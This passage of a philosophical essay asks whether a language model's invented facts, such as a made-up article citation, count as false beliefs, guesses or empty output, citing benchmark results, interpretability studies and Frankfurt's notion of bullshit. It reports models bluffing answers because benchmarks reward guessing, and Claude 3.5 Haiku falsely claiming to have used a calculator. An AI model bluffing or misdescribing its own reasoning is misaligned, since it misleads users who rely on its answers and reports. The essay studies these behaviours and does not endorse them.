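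In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), which runs the benchmark, reported that even the best models were right only marginally more often than they were wrong. Scores have risen a great deal since. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* now lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with a score of 54, meaning 54 more right answers than wrong ones per hundred questions. Claude Fable 5.1 gets the most questions right, 68%, but its score is 46, so it must get about 22% wrong. The other 10% or so includes abstentions. When this model doesn't give the right answer, it therefore gives a wrong one about two times in three.

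Not all models guess when they can't answer a factual question correctly. According to *Jais 3* (2026), the six Arabic-centred models it describes mostly abstain on such questions, provided they think at length first. Most of the open models in the comparison, and two of the three frontier models, mostly guessed.

In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues asked two OpenAI models the 4,326 factual questions in a test called SimpleQA, once with no further instruction and once with an instruction to make a best guess.

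| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

The number of false statements a model makes is a poor measure of how many falsehoods it believes. One sentence in the prompt nearly quadrupled GPT-5-mini's wrong answers, but that sentence is unlikely to have given the model thousands of new false beliefs. *KGHaluBench* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, both matched the facts 38.8% of the time, but Llama hallucinated in 30% of its answers and Gemma in 59%, because Llama abstained more.

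These percentages also can't show that most of a model's beliefs are false, because they depend on which questions the testers choose. A test on capital cities and what umbrellas are for would give a very different number.

### Three readings of the Ellwood article

So the truth constraint can hold even if the model invents many facts. The interpreter still has to choose among at least three readings of the model's reference to Ellwood's article. On the *false-belief* reading, the model believes that Ellwood wrote it. On the *guessing* reading, the model has low credence that the article exists but offers it as its best attempt at an answer. On the *no-belief* reading, the model has written something that looks like a reference without having any belief or credence about the article.

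| Test | False belief | Guess | No belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again in new conversations | The same article each time | Often different articles, the likelier ones more often | Whatever the wording and the random draw produce |
| Ask how confident it is | High confidence | Low confidence, if it reports honestly | A figure unrelated to whether it is right |
| Announce a penalty for errors | It still cites the article | It abstains | Any extra caution falls on right and wrong answers alike |
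| See what it does with the article later | It relies on it, in other conversations too | It drops or checks it when something depends on it | It carries on from the text in front of it, and no further |

None of these tests is decisive alone. Someone who has to guess a number between one and ten may say seven every time, so a repeated answer can come from a guess as well as a belief. A guesser who has learned to sound sure will also report high confidence.

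### Asking again

Resampling became a standard test for hallucination after Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published a method based on *semantic entropy* in *Nature* in 2024. A program collects several answers to one question, groups the ones that mean the same thing, and measures how evenly the answers are spread across the groups:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

Here p₁ is the share of answers in the first group, and so on. If ten requests for a source all produce Ellwood's article, H is 0. If nine do and one produces something else, H is 0.47. If all ten produce different articles, H is 3.32, which strongly suggests that the model is making them up.

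Some invented facts fail this test badly. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the right date is in the autumn. We can't sensibly attribute a false belief about the birthday to the model, because there is no single date that it consistently gives.

A more recent paper on the same kind of test, *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, treats incompatible answers as a sign that the model has no stable underlying belief. That is right if "belief" means settling on one answer. But a model with a credence of 5% in each of twenty dates would also give different answers on different occasions, so a spread of answers is evidence against the false-belief reading but doesn't show which of the other two is correct.

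Other invented facts are stable. For the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues had each of four models answer every SimpleQA question twice and abstain if it judged that its two answers disagreed. We can calculate from the published scores how many wrong answers passed this check.

| Model | Wrong answers without the check | Wrong answers with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 14% |
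| Grok 4 | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 20% |

About a third of the wrong answers from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok survived the check, as did about two-thirds of Claude's. Without the check, only Claude often declined to answer, doing so on about a third of the questions. A plausible explanation is that it had already held back most of its less certain guesses, so its remaining errors were ones it would repeat. Repeated errors are the best candidates for false beliefs, though some may be guesses that happen to come out the same way twice.

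### What a penalty brings out

Kalai and colleagues mainly argue that training has not removed guessing because most benchmarks reward it. These benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is always at least as good. Developers choose between models partly by these scores, which favours models that guess. Kalai and colleagues compare the models to students who bluff in an exam.

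"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and abstaining earns 0. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. Penalties of 3 and 9 raise the threshold to 75% and 90%.

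The four models abstained more as the threshold rose, and they must have withheld mostly answers that would have been wrong. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5 averaged 0.05 points per question when the prompt didn't mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did. Grok 4 went from 0.02 to 0.22. If talk of penalties had just made cautious-sounding text more probable, so that the models withheld answers at random, their average scores would have shrunk towards zero.

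GPT-5-mini's figures support the same conclusion. Without an instruction to guess, it answered about 37% of the questions and got 43% of those right. When told to guess, it answered another 62% of the questions, but only about 9% of these extra answers appear to have been right. Something in the network distinguishes the answers it is likely to have right from the rest, and affects what the model does when the stakes change. That is much of what interpretationists mean by a credence, so these results favour the guessing reading over the no-belief reading for many invented answers.

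If these are credences, they are too high. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so a model that never answered would have done better. Stated confidence was even less accurate. Kalai and colleagues note that in mid-2025 most models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, had calibration errors above 70%, so their reported confidence was far from their accuracy. Pretraining may not be the cause, since the pretrained GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well, and reinforcement learning made the match worse. An interpreter should therefore give more weight to what a model does when errors are heavily penalized than to the confidence it reports.

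### A name that looks familiar

Research on models' internal activity helps explain why they guess even when told not to. In 2025, researchers traced the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it declines to answer by default. A group of features, or patterns of activity, that they labelled "can't answer" becomes active in any conversation with a user. Other features, labelled "known answer", respond to familiar people and topics and suppress the refusal. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it apologises and says that it can't find a record of him. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

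They then looked at a naturally occurring hallucination. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. When asked for one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it replied that it couldn't name any with confidence. The researchers found that the features for familiar names were weakly active for Karpathy and were holding back the refusal. When they suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. They caution that their account is partial, because the changes they had to make were large and switching on the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse to answer about Jordan.

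*Do I Know This Entity?* reports similar signals for athletes, films and other subjects. Changing them could make a model refuse questions about familiar subjects or invent details about unfamiliar ones. The signals came from pretraining, and later training seems to have adapted them for refusals. The paper describes them as a kind of self-knowledge.

Recognising a name is different from knowing the answer, though. In Karpathy's case, the model's readiness to answer seems to have depended much more on how familiar he was than on how likely the answer was to be right. This complicates the guessing reading, on which the model weighs the chance of being right against the penalty for being wrong. The model may often start to answer because the subject is familiar, and only then produce the most plausible title it can.

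Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*, are more pessimistic about self-knowledge. They separate hallucinations that draw on real associations with the subject from hallucinations detached from it. The first kind arises through much the same internal process as the recall of a fact, and they conclude that a network's internal states show patterns of recall rather than truth. The Karpathy answer looks like an error of the first kind, since he is known for work in the field of the paper. If the model treats the false association as it treats its true ones, and gives the same title every time, it is natural to read the answer as a false belief, but that reading isn't natural for a detached invention such as a random sport.

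### Defining what does not exist

The remaining test is how a model later treats something it has made up. Testing this within the same conversation shows little, because Ellwood's article is already in the context window. The interpreter learns more by opening a new conversation and asking whether Ellwood ever wrote about bridges.

*PhantomBench* (2026) ran a similar test with invented terms and entities. On average, models hallucinated 33.4% of the time when asked what one of them meant, but wrongly said that it existed only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it did. If both kinds of question covered the same terms equally, then in at least half the cases where a model supplied a meaning, it would not have said that the thing existed. Someone can define "unicorn" without believing in unicorns because the word has an established meaning, but these terms had none. At least half of the invented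 definitions therefore seem to be something other than false beliefs. Hallucination rates varied widely between models, from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3.

A person who gave the definition and the denial together would sound odd. The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 language models understand this. They described a speaker called Robin and asked the models whether what Robin said made sense.

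Overall, the models ranked such sentences between ordinary ones and outright contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences made little difference. When Robin was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, the models accepted the sentence 53 percentage points more often with reasoning and 40 points more often without. So they were responding to whether Robin was asserting something, not just to a familiar string of words.

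Zheng and colleagues then asked each model what Robin would say in various states of mind, and which states of mind could lie behind what she said. Most models answered that Robin would assert only what she believed, even against her evidence. But when they interpreted the paradoxical sentence, they often allowed states of mind in which, according to their other answers, she would never have said it. Reasoning made these mismatches more common. In their working notes, models often recalled a rule about the paradox, and some named Moore in more than 89% of cases. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers.

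All of this concerns Robin. The study doesn't test whether a model believes its own statements, and a model could know the rule about assertion while breaking it. But the study does rule out the argument that a model which recognises the oddness of Moore's sentence must be treating its own statements as expressions of belief.

### Indifference to the truth

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that chatbots don't hallucinate, because to hallucinate is to misperceive something and chatbots perceive nothing. They prefer the term "bullshit", which Harry Frankfurt used for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Frankfurt distinguished this from lying, which requires keeping track of the truth in order to hide it. They divide bullshit into a *hard* form, which involves an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims,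 and a *soft* form, which doesn't. They think ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, even when it happens to be true.

Indifference is compatible with guessing, although it is often taken as a version of the no-belief reading. A student who bluffs in an exam has plenty of beliefs but is willing to write something she doesn't believe. Indifference concerns how speech relates to belief, so the interpreter can accept a gap between the two without denying that the speaker has beliefs.

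One objection is that only something capable of caring about the truth can be indifferent to it, so the charge of indifference gives chatbots too much credit. Hicks and his co-authors can answer that the soft form of the charge requires only that nothing in the system aims at the truth. A better objection is that we can no longer safely assume this of chatbots in general. Developers now train models to abstain, and models told the penalty for an error withhold answers that are more likely to be wrong, which a process with no sensitivity to truth would not do.

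Sensitivity to truth also varies within a single model. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the square root of 0.64 and found the calculation in its internal activity. When they asked it for the cosine of 23,423, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and they found no sign of any calculation. They called this bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense but allowed that their method might have missed something. Hicks, Humphries and Slater's claim that language models are indifferent to truth seems right about the cosine but wrong about the square root.

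### Charity or humanity

Charity and the principle of humanity lead to different interpretations of what the model says about Ellwood's article. A charitable interpreter, who makes the model's beliefs true wherever she can, will always prefer to call an invented fact a guess or an empty statement, because neither adds a false belief. That is a bad policy for stable errors. If the model cites the article in every conversation, stands by it when a mistake would have serious consequences and adds it to a reading list unprompted, she should say that the model believes the article exists.

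The principle of humanity lets an interpreter attribute to a model the mistakes that she would make in its place. It works best for errors that the model picked up from its training text, since a human reader of the same text might well share them. It also makes some sense of guessing, since most people have bluffed in an exam. The comparison is imperfect because a student guesses to gain marks, and a user who asks a factual question isn't awarding any. The model's guess may be just a habit left over from training. But the comparison holds where a model adjusts its guessing to the penalty for wrong answers stated in the prompt, as a sensible student would.

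Other errors require the interpreter to stretch her imagination. She can picture seeing "DEEPSEEK" as four symbols and having to guess the letters inside them, and she can compare the Karpathy case to greeting a familiar face by the wrong name. She will find it much harder to imagine being someone who, when asked for a birthday only if they know it, gives a different date each time. The familiarity of the name may explain why the model gives a date at all, and random sampling may explain why the date changes, but these are causes, not reasons anyone could act on. The principle of humanity therefore helps no more than the principle of charity here, and the interpreter does better to take the design stance.

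The principle of humanity is therefore better for inherited errors and for some bluffs, partly because it allows an interpreter to conclude that a model is simply wrong. But she can't tell from either principle which kind of error she is looking at. Before she applies either one to Ellwood, she should ask the model for a source in ten new conversations. If it gives ten different authors, it has no false belief that needs explaining.
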